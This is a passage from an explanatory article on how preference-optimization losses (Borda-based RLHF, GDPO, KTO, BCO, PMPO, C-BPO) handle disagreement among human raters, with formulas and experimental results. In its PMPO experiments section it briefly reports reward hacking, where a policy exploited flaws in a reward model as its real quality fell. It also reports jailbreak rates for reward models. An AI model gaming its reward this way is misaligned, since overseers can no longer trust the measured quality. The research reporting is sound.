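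Shirali and colleagues give a numerical example. Ninety per cent of users slightly prefer *b*, with a reward of 1 against 0.5 for *a*. The other 10% find *b* offensive and give it a reward of −10. The average reward is 0.5 for *a* and −0.1 for *b*, but *b* has the higher Borda count, 0.53 to 0.47.

Better algorithms cannot fix this if the labels are anonymous. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average rewards from such comparisons, and Shirali and colleagues extended the proof to a wider class of preference models. One of their arguments starts with a population whose average reward favours *b*. If we replace nine-tenths of its members, chosen at random, with people who don't care either way, and multiply the rewards of those who remain by ten, the average rewards stay the same. But 90% of the labels are now coin tosses, so $p$ lies between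 0.45 and 0.55. With a larger share of indifferent people, the labels can come arbitrarily close to an even split, whichever response had the higher average reward.

Shirali and colleagues argue for targeting the average reward because comparisons reveal a person's rewards only up to an added constant, and only weighted averages of people's rewards rank responses the same way whatever those constants are. They accept that the choice is partly social and political, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count limits those people's influence because each of them still casts one vote per comparison.

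The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport. Someone who ranks *a* first, *b* second and *c* last can help *a* by falsely labelling *c* as better than *b*, because this lowers the Borda count of *a*'s main rival.

### Detecting disagreement, and recording who disagrees

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each response instead of one score. In the simpler of their two versions, each response has a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and the predicted probability that *a* wins is

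$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A near-even split can now come from similar means or from a wide spread. The formula treats the two scores as independent draws, although one person, with one set of tastes, judges both responses.

They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. When a developer pools the two halves, the criterion becomes hidden context, because the model has no information about which one applied to each pair. The model's estimate of how much variation the responses themselves explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness half and 0.77 for the harmlessness half, but it dropped to 0.53 for the pooled data, which revealed the conflict.

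They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. Their second version, which assigns probabilities to a set of fixed scores, did so for 32.1% when they used its mean score. The rate fell to 13.4% when they used the 1st percentile, near the bottom of each answer's range. With this scoring, accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from penalising answers that some labels rated very low. This suits safety better than length, where it would favour answers that nobody strongly dislikes. They didn't train a chatbot with these reward models.

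If the dataset records who gave each label, training can use more methods, such as computing a separate gradient for each group. Shirali and colleagues consider the most favourable case, in which one user of every type labels every pair. If all the types are equally common and follow the Bradley–Terry model, a modified DPO loss that uses only unanimous pairs leads to the best policy for the average reward. This works because the odds of a unanimous vote for *a* against a unanimous vote for *b* are the product of each type's odds, so the log odds are the sum of the types' reward differences.

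However, the loss ignores every pair on which people disagree. They proved that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly on such labels and reliably finds this optimum must also ignore those pairs.

In a test on Llama-3-8B with three simulated user types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts, the new loss raised the policy's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7% of test pairs. To build the training data, Shirali and colleagues resampled the simulated users' preferences for each pair until all three agreed. Real people with firm opposite tastes might never agree, even if asked repeatedly. Shirali and colleagues suggest a more practical method, which is to fit a reward model for each type, average the scores, and use the averages to relabel the pairs before ordinary training.

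### Predicting the split instead of settling it

A developer may want the model to reproduce a group's range of opinions, for example to simulate answers to a survey. Yao, Cai and colleagues tested whether DPO can do this in *No Preference Left Behind* (2024). They used GPT-3.5 to rephrase questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice survey questions about global issues, and to write a response for each answer option. They then built preference pairs for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. The preferred responses followed the distribution of opinion in each country, and the rejected ones expressed other opinions drawn at random.

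The experiments used DPO to train two small models, GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia (2.8 billion). When the preferred response in a pair expressed the most common opinion, its implicit reward rose relative to that of the rejected response during training. When the preferred response expressed the least common opinion, its implicit reward stayed below that of the rejected response, and the gap kept widening.

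Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that DPO struggles to learn minority preferences. When two labels contradict each other, however, the result follows from the definition of the margin. If the margin is $m$ for the majority's label, it is $-m$ for the minority's, so one must fall when the other rises. A policy can minimise the DPO loss exactly and still have a negative margin on every minority label.

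Their remedy, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), has the model state a belief $b$ before it responds. A belief here is a degree of agreement with some position, such as "somewhat good job" in answer to a question about the European Union's climate policy. The probability of a response becomes

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{b}\pi(b\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid b,x)$$

The loss has two parts, one for each factor. The first trains the model to match its probabilities for the beliefs to their shares in the group, and to predict the belief attached to each example. The second is a DPO loss with the belief added to the prompt. The labels then no longer conflict when a response praising the climate policy is preferred under a favourable belief and rejected under a critical one.

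With GDPO, the implicit-reward difference rose for both majority and minority pairs. Yao and colleagues also measured how far the models' distribution of beliefs was from the real one, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Country | Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | GPT-2 Large | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
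| United States | Pythia-2.8B | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | GPT-2 Large | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| Pakistan | Pythia-2.8B | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | GPT-2 Large | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| South Africa | Pythia-2.8B | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

In all six cases, DPO left the model further from the group's opinions than supervised fine-tuning had. The formula for the odds suggests this happened because the reference model had already partly learned the distribution of opinions, and DPO multiplies its odds by the same preferences again. On the climate question, 56% of respondents chose "somewhat good job" and 8% chose "very bad job", a ratio of 7 to 1. If the reference model reproduces that ratio exactly, the best DPO policy has a ratio of 49 to 1 with $\beta$ at 1, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the ratio larger.

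GDPO's advantage on this measure is unsurprising, since part of its loss trains the belief distribution directly. When Yao and colleagues trained with each part separately, only the belief-matching part greatly narrowed the gap. A model can also state the right belief and then write a response that doesn't express it. For the US version of Pythia, GPT-4o judged that the response contained the stated belief in 58% of cases after training with GDPO and 47% after DPO. The distribution of opinions in the responses could therefore still differ from the group's.

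Yao and colleagues also tried GDPO on Amazon film reviews, with the star rating as the belief and the review as the response. GDPO again came closest to the real ratings and best matched reviews to ratings. Both datasets include explicit beliefs, which most preference data lacks. They suggest inferring missing beliefs with software that detects a text's stance. GDPO also needs a separate model for each group.

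Reproducing a group's split in preferences is a sensible aim for a simulated survey but less so for an assistant. Suppose 60% of users want a short answer about sleep and 40% want a detailed one. A model that doesn't know who is asking, and gives short and detailed answers in those proportions, matches the user's preference 52% of the time. A model that always answers briefly matches it 60% of the time. To do better than 60%, the model needs information about the person asking.

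## Separate losses for approval and disapproval

Developers can't use the DPO loss if their product collects only thumbs up and thumbs down. A thumbs down on the detailed sleep answer, *b*, comes without a second answer, so there is no margin to compute. KTO and BCO, both from 2024, compare *b*'s implicit reward with a baseline called the reference point. An approval pushes the implicit reward up relative to the reference point, a disapproval pushes it down, and developers can give the two pushes different weights. PMPO, also from 2024, has no reference point and relies on a KL term instead. The three losses lead to different results when people disagree about *b*.

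### KTO

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gambles. People see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. Each additional dollar matters less the further they are from that point, and losses matter more than gains of the same size. The psychologists estimated in 1992 that the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues applied the same idea to responses, but replaced the original curve with a sigmoid because the curve made training numerically unstable.

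Let $\hat r$ be the implicit reward of a response and $z$ the reference point. The loss for one label is

$$\text{approved: }\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\hat r-z)\big]\qquad\text{disapproved: }\lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(z-\hat r)\big]$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, for desirable and undesirable responses, are both 1 by default. The first expression falls as $\hat r$ rises, so an approval makes the response more likely, while the second falls as $\hat r$ falls, so a disapproval makes it less likely.

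The reference point is $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which equals the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses. Sampling those responses during training would be slow, so KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the implicit rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the matched pairs because people often chose those responses as clearly good or bad examples, which gives them unusually extreme rewards. If the policy raises the reward of an approved response through a crude change to everything it generates, the reference point rises too, and the loss barely improves.

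For a response with a share $q$ of approvals, let $u=\hat r-z$ be its distance from the reference point, and hold $z$ fixed. The average loss and its slope are

$$\mathcal{L}(u)=q\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(u)\big]+(1-q)\lambda_U\,\sigma(u)$$

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{du}=-\big[q\lambda_D-(1-q)\lambda_U\big]\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$$

The product $\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$ is always positive, so the sign of the bracket determines whether training makes *b* more or less likely. When 60% of people approve of *b* and both weights are 1, the bracket is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and training makes *b* more likely. Doubling $\lambda_U$ changes the bracket to 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so training makes *b* less likely even though the feedback is the same.

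No finite value of $u$ minimises this loss. The response keeps moving in the winning direction until the gradient becomes too small to have much effect. The product $\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$ is 0.25 at the reference point, 0.045 at a distance of 3 and 0.007 at a distance of 5. At 60% approval the net push is a fifth of what it would be if everyone approved, but it points the same way. KTO scales the effect of both kinds of label by this same product, so the minority's labels never balance the majority's as they do in DPO.

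Changing the reference point $z$ changes the size of the steps but not the sign of the bracket, so the direction of the steps doesn't depend on $z$. In live products few responses receive two labels, but the calculation still applies to a kind of response, such as long answers to practical questions, to the extent that training moves all responses of that kind together.

### Weights that balance the dataset also settle disputes

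Approvals and disapprovals are rarely equally common. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that make the total weight of the approvals between 1 and 1.5 times that of the disapprovals. With $n_D$ approvals and $n_U$ disapprovals,

$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac{3}{2}$$

For a dataset with one approval to every ten disapprovals, this means setting $\lambda_U$ to 1 and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15.

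But the same weights also apply to every response that people disagree about. Setting the bracket to zero shows that KTO pushes a response up when

$$q>\frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D+\lambda_U}$$

With equal weights, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 1/11, or about 9%, when $\lambda_D$ is 10, and to about 6% when $\lambda_D$ is 15. At either of these higher values, training would push up an answer that nine out of ten people dislike.

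The 9% is also the share of approvals in the whole dataset. When the two total weights are equal, the threshold equals the dataset's approval rate, so KTO makes responses with above-average approval more likely and the rest less likely. When approvals dominate, the threshold rises above 50%. For data like the October 2024 sample from Claude, with 75.7% approvals, the recommended range puts the threshold between 68% and 76%, so *b*, with 60% approval, would become less likely.

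Comparing each response with the average makes sense if the imbalance comes from how the developer collected the labels, such as when a product asks for feedback mainly after something goes wrong. It makes less sense if most responses really were bad, because training then reinforces responses that most people dislike. The dataset's average also mixes easy and hard prompts, so even the best response to a hard prompt can fall below it.

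Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the range by experiment, judging it by benchmark results rather than by how it resolved disagreements. For tasks where avoiding bad outputs matters most, such as preventing toxic text, they suggest giving disapprovals the larger total weight. The choice of weights can greatly affect accuracy. In one experiment with $\lambda_U$ fixed at 1, accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, was 52.6% with $\lambda_D$ at 1, 30.5% at 0.5, and 45.3% at 2.

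### Contradictory pairs and extreme examples

KTO can also train on preference pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues treat the winner of each pair as approved and the loser as disapproved, a conversion they call naive. If a share $p$ of people prefer *a* to *b*, then *a* has an approval share of $p$ and *b* has one of $1-p$. With equal weights, the bracket is $2p-1$ for *a* and $-(2p-1)$ for *b*, so any majority for *a* pushes *a* up and *b* down.

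This calculation is the basis for their theorem that each KTO update makes the majority's response more likely relative to the minority's when a prompt has only two possible responses and the weights are equal.

The guarantee depends on the equal weights. If $p$ is 0.6 and $\lambda_U$ is twice $\lambda_D$, the bracket is −0.2 for *a* and −0.8 for *b*. Both responses get a downward push, but their probabilities must add up to 1, so one probability has to rise. With these weights, the theorem's equations imply that if the reference model writes *b* more than 80% of the time, the first step makes *b* more likely, although most people prefer *a*.

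Ethayarajh and colleagues list the majority rule among KTO's risks. They note that it conflicts with many theories of fairness, including Rawls's. They also note that widespread use of KTO could make people's tastes more alike if those tastes adapt to the models people use.

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* proves that an example's contribution to KTO's gradient tends to zero as its implicit reward moves far from the reference point in either direction. DPO also gives little weight to labels that agree with the policy, but it gives far more weight than KTO to labels that strongly contradict it. For an approved response at $u=-5$, KTO's weight is 0.007, while a loss built on the log of the sigmoid, like DPO's, gives 0.993, about 150 times as much.

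In KTO, approving a response has little effect if its reward is already very negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as partly an advantage, because such a response may be mislabelled. They accept that KTO may also fail to learn from examples that are hard but necessary, and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data to reduce this risk. A minority with settled tastes can produce the same pattern as mislabelling. Suppose most users disapprove of one-sentence answers, and training has already pushed the reward for such answers far below the reference point. Approvals from the users who like them then have almost no effect, just as accidental approvals would.

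### BCO

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the problem as one of classification. Their method, BCO, trains the policy so that its implicit reward predicts which label a response received. With $D^+$ as the approved responses, $D^-$ as the disapproved ones and $\delta$ as the reference point, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCO}}=\mathbb{E}_{D^+}\big[-\log\sigma(\hat r-\delta)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{D^-}\big[-\log\sigma(\delta-\hat r)\big]$$

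$$\delta=\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}_{D^+}[\hat r]+\mathbb{E}_{D^-}[\hat r]\Big)$$

BCO sets the reference point midway between the average implicit rewards of the two sets. It uses a moving average of this midpoint to keep training stable.

Jung and colleagues justify the loss by its relation to DPO's. For any two numbers $s$ and $t$,

$$(1+e^{-s})(1+e^{-t})=1+e^{-(s+t)}+e^{-s}+e^{-t}$$

The left side is therefore always larger than $1+e^{-(s+t)}$, and taking logarithms gives $-\log\sigma(s+t)<-\log\sigma(s)-\log\sigma(t)$. Let $s$ be the winner's implicit reward minus $\delta$, and $t$ be $\delta$ minus the loser's. The $\delta$ cancels in $s+t$, so the left side of this inequality is the DPO loss and the right side is the BCO loss. Training with BCO therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even when nobody has compared two responses directly. For a single pair, the gap between the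 two losses is smallest when $\delta$ is halfway between the two rewards, which is why BCO uses the midpoint.

If every label has the same weight and the reference point is again held fixed, the average loss for one response with approval share $q$ has the same form as DPO's for one pair, with $q$ in place of $p$ and the distance from the reference point, $u=\hat r-\delta$, in place of the margin $m$. It is therefore lowest where $\sigma(u)=q$. At 60% approval, *b* settles 0.41 above the reference point, and at 90%, 2.20 above. The minority's labels affect both where the response settles and how fast it gets there.

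As with DPO, a small $\beta$ turns this compromise into a large change in probability. At 60% approval and with $\beta$ at 0.1, the change for *b* is 58-fold compared with a response exactly at the reference point. The reference point $\delta$ can also be negative. If it is −1, *b* settles at an implicit reward of −0.59 and becomes less likely than it was before training, even though most people approve of it.

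The loss as Jung and colleagues define it averages the approvals and the disapprovals separately. Each label in the smaller set therefore counts for more, much as in KTO's correction. If $Q$ is the approval share of the whole dataset, the balance moves to

$$u^*=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{Q}{1-Q}$$

A response with average approval now settles at the reference point. In the dataset with one approval for every ten disapprovals, *b*, with 60% approval, settles 2.71 above the reference point, as if 94% of people had approved of it. In the Claude sample, where average approval is 75.7%, *b* would settle 0.73 below the reference point with the same 60% approval.

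Jung and colleagues also criticise KTO's rule that the reference point can't be negative. The average implicit reward of responses drawn from the reference model is $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, so it must fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. They argue that the rule stops this average from falling and so keeps the policy too close to the reference model. Since KTO's reference point doesn't affect whether training raises or lowers the probability of a single response, any such harm must come from its effect on the size of the updates.

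### PMPO

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, start from a different question, which is how to maximise the probability that a response succeeds. Their method, PMPO, adapts an earlier reinforcement-learning algorithm called MPO. Learning from successes alone is simple, because the policy just imitates them. To use failures as well, Abdolmaleki and colleagues rewrite the probability of success as 1 minus the probability of failure. Imitating the successes then becomes imitating everything the reference model writes, minus the failures. PMPO combines the two forms and maximises

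$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{D^+}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{D^-}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

The weight $w$ is between 0 and 1. At 1, the policy learns only from approved responses, and at 0, only from disapproved ones. Abdolmaleki and colleagues recommend starting at 0.5 if the two kinds of feedback are equally reliable.

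PMPO has no sigmoid, so the downward push on a response's log-probability doesn't weaken as the response becomes rare, and the KL term has to limit it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the KL term averages over the policy's own responses. PMPO's KL term averages over responses sampled from the reference model, so it penalises the policy for making any of those responses much less likely. Here $\beta$ multiplies the KL term directly, and a larger value again keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

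Suppose a response has approval share $q$, and each approval has weight $w$ and each disapproval has weight $1-w$. The upward push is $wq$ and the downward push is $(1-w)(1-q)$, so the net upward push is $q-(1-w)$. At 60% approval and $w=0.5$, the pushes are 0.30 up and 0.20 down, so the labels favour the response. If $w$ is one third, the pushes are 0.20 up and 0.27 down, so the labels count against it.

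To include the KL term, suppose that the labelled responses come from the reference model, so that each appears in the data as often as the model writes it. The objective then becomes a sum over responses, up to a constant:

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big[q(y)-(1-w)+\beta\big]\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

If all the brackets are positive, the policy that maximises this sum is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big[q(y)+\beta-(1-w)\big]$$

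When $\beta=1-w$, the bracket equals $q$. Abdolmaleki and colleagues set both $\beta$ and $w$ to 0.5 in most of their experiments with both kinds of feedback. At those values, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by its approval share and rescales the results to add up to 1. This multiplies the odds of a response with 60% approval over one with 40% by 1.5. BCO with $\beta$ at 0.1 multiplies the same odds by about 3,300. Raising PMPO's $\beta$ to 2 reduces its factor from 1.5 to 1.1.

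If $\beta$ is smaller than $1-w$, the bracket is negative for a response that nobody approves of. The objective then has no maximum, because making that response rarer always increases it. Abdolmaleki and colleagues likewise found that training a language model on disapproved responses alone was stable only if $\beta$ was above $1-w$. The exact limit depends on how common each label is, because PMPO, like BCO, averages the two sets separately.

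In this full solution, a response becomes more likely if its approval share is above the average for that prompt, even if its labels alone would make it less likely. A smaller $w$ pushes every response down by the same extra amount, but these pushes cancel out because the probabilities must add up to 1. They don't cancel out for a response that appears in the data far more often than the reference model would write it, because the KL term is weak there and the balance of the response's labels determines whether it becomes more or less likely.

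The table compares the three losses for different approval shares. The KTO columns give the value of the bracket, where a positive number means an upward push. The BCO column gives how far from the reference point the response settles when all labels count equally. The PMPO column gives the factor that multiplies the response's original probability before rescaling, with $w$ and $\beta$ both set to 0.5.

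| Share approving | KTO, equal weights | KTO, λ_U doubled | KTO, λ_D = 10 | BCO | PMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | −1.7 | +0.1 | −2.20 | 0.1 |
| 40% | −0.2 | −0.8 | +3.4 | −0.41 | 0.4 |
| 60% | +0.2 | −0.2 | +5.6 | +0.41 | 0.6 |
| 90% | +0.8 | +0.7 | +8.9 | +2.20 | 0.9 |

A more recent method, PRO, makes the comparison with the average explicit. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) splits the DPO loss into one part that depends on the labels and another that only ties the policy to the reference model. The first part multiplies each response's log-probability by a score, its Borda count minus one half. For binary feedback, PRO replaces this score with the response's average label minus the average over all labelled responses. Training raises the response's probability if the score is positive and lowers it if the score is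 negative. The second part of the loss counteracts this change, so the probability settles at a level that depends on the score, as in BCO.

### Experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO by training models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on three public datasets of human preferences. They had GPT-4 compare the models' responses with the target responses for supervised fine-tuning. When supervised fine-tuning came first, KTO roughly matched DPO at every size. Without that stage, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the Pythia models showed no significant difference.

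A later test used versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on OpenAssistant, one of the three datasets. GPT-4 preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's own in 65.2% of comparisons and DPO's in 60.0%, a difference that was not significant. Human judges, who made 214 comparisons for each method, preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's own in 72.9% and DPO's in 62.1%, a significant difference.

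"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" tested whether the method depends on paired data by discarding 90% of the approved responses and raising the weight on the rest, $\lambda_D$, to 13.33. The resulting 7-billion-parameter Llama model still did better than one trained with DPO on the full data. At that weight, a response is pushed up if more than about 7% of its ratings are approvals. The comparison measured average performance, so it doesn't show what happened to the responses people disagreed about.

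Jung and colleagues viewed KTO less favourably. The 2025 version of their paper tests four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o as the judge. On two datasets of pairs, KTO improved on supervised fine-tuning but usually did worse than DPO, while BCO roughly matched DPO. They also used HelpSteer2, which scores responses for helpfulness, and counted a score of 4 as a thumbs up and anything lower as a thumbs down. On this dataset, BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat it only on the smaller ones.

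One possible reason for the different conclusions is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Ethayarajh and colleagues say KTO usually works best at 2 to 10 times DPO's learning rate. Jung and colleagues used the same settings for every method except the number of passes through the data, which may have put KTO at a disadvantage. However, Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default learning rate in most of their own comparisons, and KTO still did well.

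The two groups also disagree about the shape of the loss. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's sigmoid with its logarithm, which BCO uses, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. Jung and colleagues found that with a reference point of zero, the logarithmic loss worked worse than DPO, but it improved noticeably when they used the midpoint. The logarithm may therefore need BCO's reference point to work well, though the two groups used different models and tests.

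Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested PMPO on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with 500,000 prompts. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. The top two counted as approved and the bottom two as disapproved. Using both sets raised the reward faster than using either alone, and the result was competitive with DPO. Using both also led to the fastest reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward model. Partway through training, the policy's answers got worse, as judged by GPT-4, while the reward stayed high.

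Abdolmaleki and colleagues showed more clearly what disapprovals add, using a simulated robot that stacks blocks. Training the robot to imitate all the recorded attempts, good and bad, earned a reward of 24. Adding only the positive signal raised the reward to 26, adding only the negative signal raised it to 77, and adding both raised it to 93. The researchers built this dataset to contain many bad attempts and few labelled good ones, and caution that the effect may be smaller in more natural data.

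These results date from 2024 or use models of that generation, which are small by current standards. Guo and colleagues compared KTO, DPO and PRO in 2025, again on 7-billion-parameter models, and tuned $\beta$ separately for each method. When Mistral was trained on UltraFeedback, DPO scored slightly higher than KTO on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following (18.4% against 17.4%, adjusted for length), but KTO scored higher on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation (5.98 against 5.52 out of 10). PRO with binary feedback scored highest on both, with 20.5% and 6.06. Neither KTO nor DPO scores consistently higher across these studies.

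Guo and colleagues also tested a more extreme imbalance by discarding 99% of the approved responses in HH-RLHF. KTO's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses fell to 22.6%, and the model produced many repeated and meaningless tokens. PRO initially did worse, at 5.6%. Raising $\beta$ helped neither method, but PRO recovered to 57.2% when they strengthened the part of its loss that keeps the policy close to the reference model. KTO's rule for data this imbalanced would set $\lambda_D$ to at least 100, so its result may also depend on that weight. When they discarded 99% of the disapproved responses instead, KTO reached 48.3% and PRO 48.9% without further tuning. A model is evidently harder to train when almost all its feedback is negative than when almost all of it is positive.

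None of these comparisons varied the amount of conflict between labels. PMPO's labels came from a reward model or a similar scoring function, which applies a single standard. The HelpSteer2 test gave each response one label based on its score, so no response had both a thumbs up and a thumbs down. The human datasets used for KTO probably contain real conflicts, and a response that won one pair and lost another would have received both labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that such contradictions explain why KTO matched or beat DPO, but they didn't measure how many there were or compare results with and without them. Researchers could test this explanation by labelling responses with known shares of approvals and measuring how much each loss changes the responses' probabilities.

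## Using other people's data as the negative signal

KTO, BCO and PMPO each train one model for everybody, including users who disagree with the majority. Training a separate model for each user avoids this compromise, but one person rarely gives enough thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train on. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses texts that people have already written. Its method, C-BPO, treats past texts by the target user (the person whose model is being trained) as approved and texts by other people (the auxiliary users) as disapproved.

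The same text can then push two models in opposite directions. Suppose Anna writes two-line product reviews and Ben writes long ones. When the developer trains Anna's model, her reviews supply the positive signal and Ben's supply the negative signal, so the model learns to write short reviews. For Ben's model, the roles swap. Each user gets a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a large model whose own parameters stay frozen. (A single model could also serve both of them if the prompt stated what each prefers.)

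The usual way to train such an adapter is supervised fine-tuning on Anna's reviews alone, which gives the model no information about how her reviews differ from anyone else's. Anna's and Ben's histories don't contain responses to the same prompt, which DPO would need, but BCO can learn from their reviews of different products.

### Shared habits in the negative data

The simplest version of the idea uses the BCO loss with the auxiliary users' texts as the disapproved set. Ma and colleagues argue that this causes a problem they call preference overlap. Different people's texts reflect shared knowledge of the task, such as the fact that a headline should summarise its article, and tastes common in a community. Ben's reviews, like Anna's, name the product, describe how it performed and use complete sentences. Labelling Ben's reviews as disapproved pushes Anna's model away from these habits as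 well as from his long-windedness.

Training on Anna's own reviews makes the shared habits more likely, while the penalty on other users' data makes them less likely, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. C-BPO tries to weaken the penalty on these habits by estimating how much of the auxiliary data resembles the target user's and subtracting that part from the penalty.

### The correction from positive-unlabelled learning

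Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier on a set of known positives and an unlabelled set that mixes positives and negatives. Here, Anna's texts are the positives, and the other users' texts are the unlabelled set, since Anna might have written some of them but not others.

Let $\ell^+=-\log\sigma(\hat r-\delta)$ be BCO's loss for treating a text as approved, and $\ell^-=-\log\sigma(\delta-\hat r)$ its loss for treating the text as disapproved. If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled texts are positive, the average of $\ell^-$ over the whole unlabelled set is a mixture:

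$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}[\ell^-]=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{positive}}[\ell^-]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{negative}}[\ell^-]$$

Nobody has marked the negatives, so the last average can't be measured directly. The other two can, and rearranging gives

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{negative}}[\ell^-]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}[\ell^-]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{positive}}[\ell^-]$$

Suppose Anna might have written 40% of the other users' texts. If $\ell^-$ averages 0.80 over all the other users' texts and 1.10 over Anna's, the right side is 0.80 − 0.4 × 1.10 = 0.36. Dividing by 0.6 gives an average of 0.60 over the texts she would not have written.

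Ma and colleagues insert this estimate into the BCO loss. With "tar" for the target user's texts and "aux" for the auxiliary users', the result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C-BPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{tar}}[\ell^+]+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\Big\{0,\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}[\ell^-]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{tar}}[\ell^-]\Big\}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0, this is BCO's loss again.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the floor at zero. A true average loss can't be negative, but the difference used to estimate it can be, especially when a flexible model fits a small set of positives too closely. Kiryo and colleagues showed this by training a neural network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones. Without the floor, the estimated training loss fell below zero while performance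 on new digits got worse. Adding the floor improved performance on new digits, and the network also did better than one trained on 100 labelled even and 50 labelled odd digits. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) also notes that the estimate can fall far below zero.

C-BPO particularly needs the floor because $\ell^-$ has no upper limit and the target user's share of it is subtracted. Without a floor, training could reduce the loss without limit by raising the implicit reward of Anna's texts. When the difference drops below zero, the second term stops contributing to the gradient, leaving only the push towards Anna's texts. This can happen early. With $\alpha$ at 0.4, the difference reaches zero once Anna's texts are about 0.64 above the reference point and the others' are equally far below it.

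### Estimating the overlap and the reference point

To estimate $\alpha$ before training, Ma and colleagues convert each text to a vector and train a classifier to distinguish the target user's texts from the other users'. They then divide the classifier's average output on the auxiliary texts by its average output on texts from the target user that it hasn't seen. If these averages are 0.2 and 0.8, $\alpha$ is 0.25.

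This procedure dates from 2008 and assumes that the known positives are a random sample of all the positives. Anna's texts aren't a random sample of the texts she might have written, and none of them is in the auxiliary set. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets are separate, but argue that the assumption holds for the features the texts share and reinterpret $\alpha$ as an empirical correction coefficient. The mathematics of positive-unlabelled learning therefore motivates the loss but doesn't guarantee that it recovers what Anna dislikes. The classifier may also respond to topic. If Anna reviews only headphones and the others review only books, the classifier can separate her texts from theirs perfectly and set $\alpha$ near zero, however similar the writing is.

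The last change is to how the reference point $\delta$ is estimated. BCO places $\delta$ midway between the average implicit rewards of the two sets but, according to Ma and colleagues, estimates those averages jointly within each batch. Because there is usually far more auxiliary data than target data, this shifts $\delta$ towards the auxiliary average. If Anna's texts average +1 and the others' average −1, the midpoint is 0, but the plain average of a batch with three auxiliary texts for each of Anna's is −0.5. C-BPO keeps a separate moving average for each set, updated at every batch, and uses the midpoint of the two.

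### Which shared traits the correction protects

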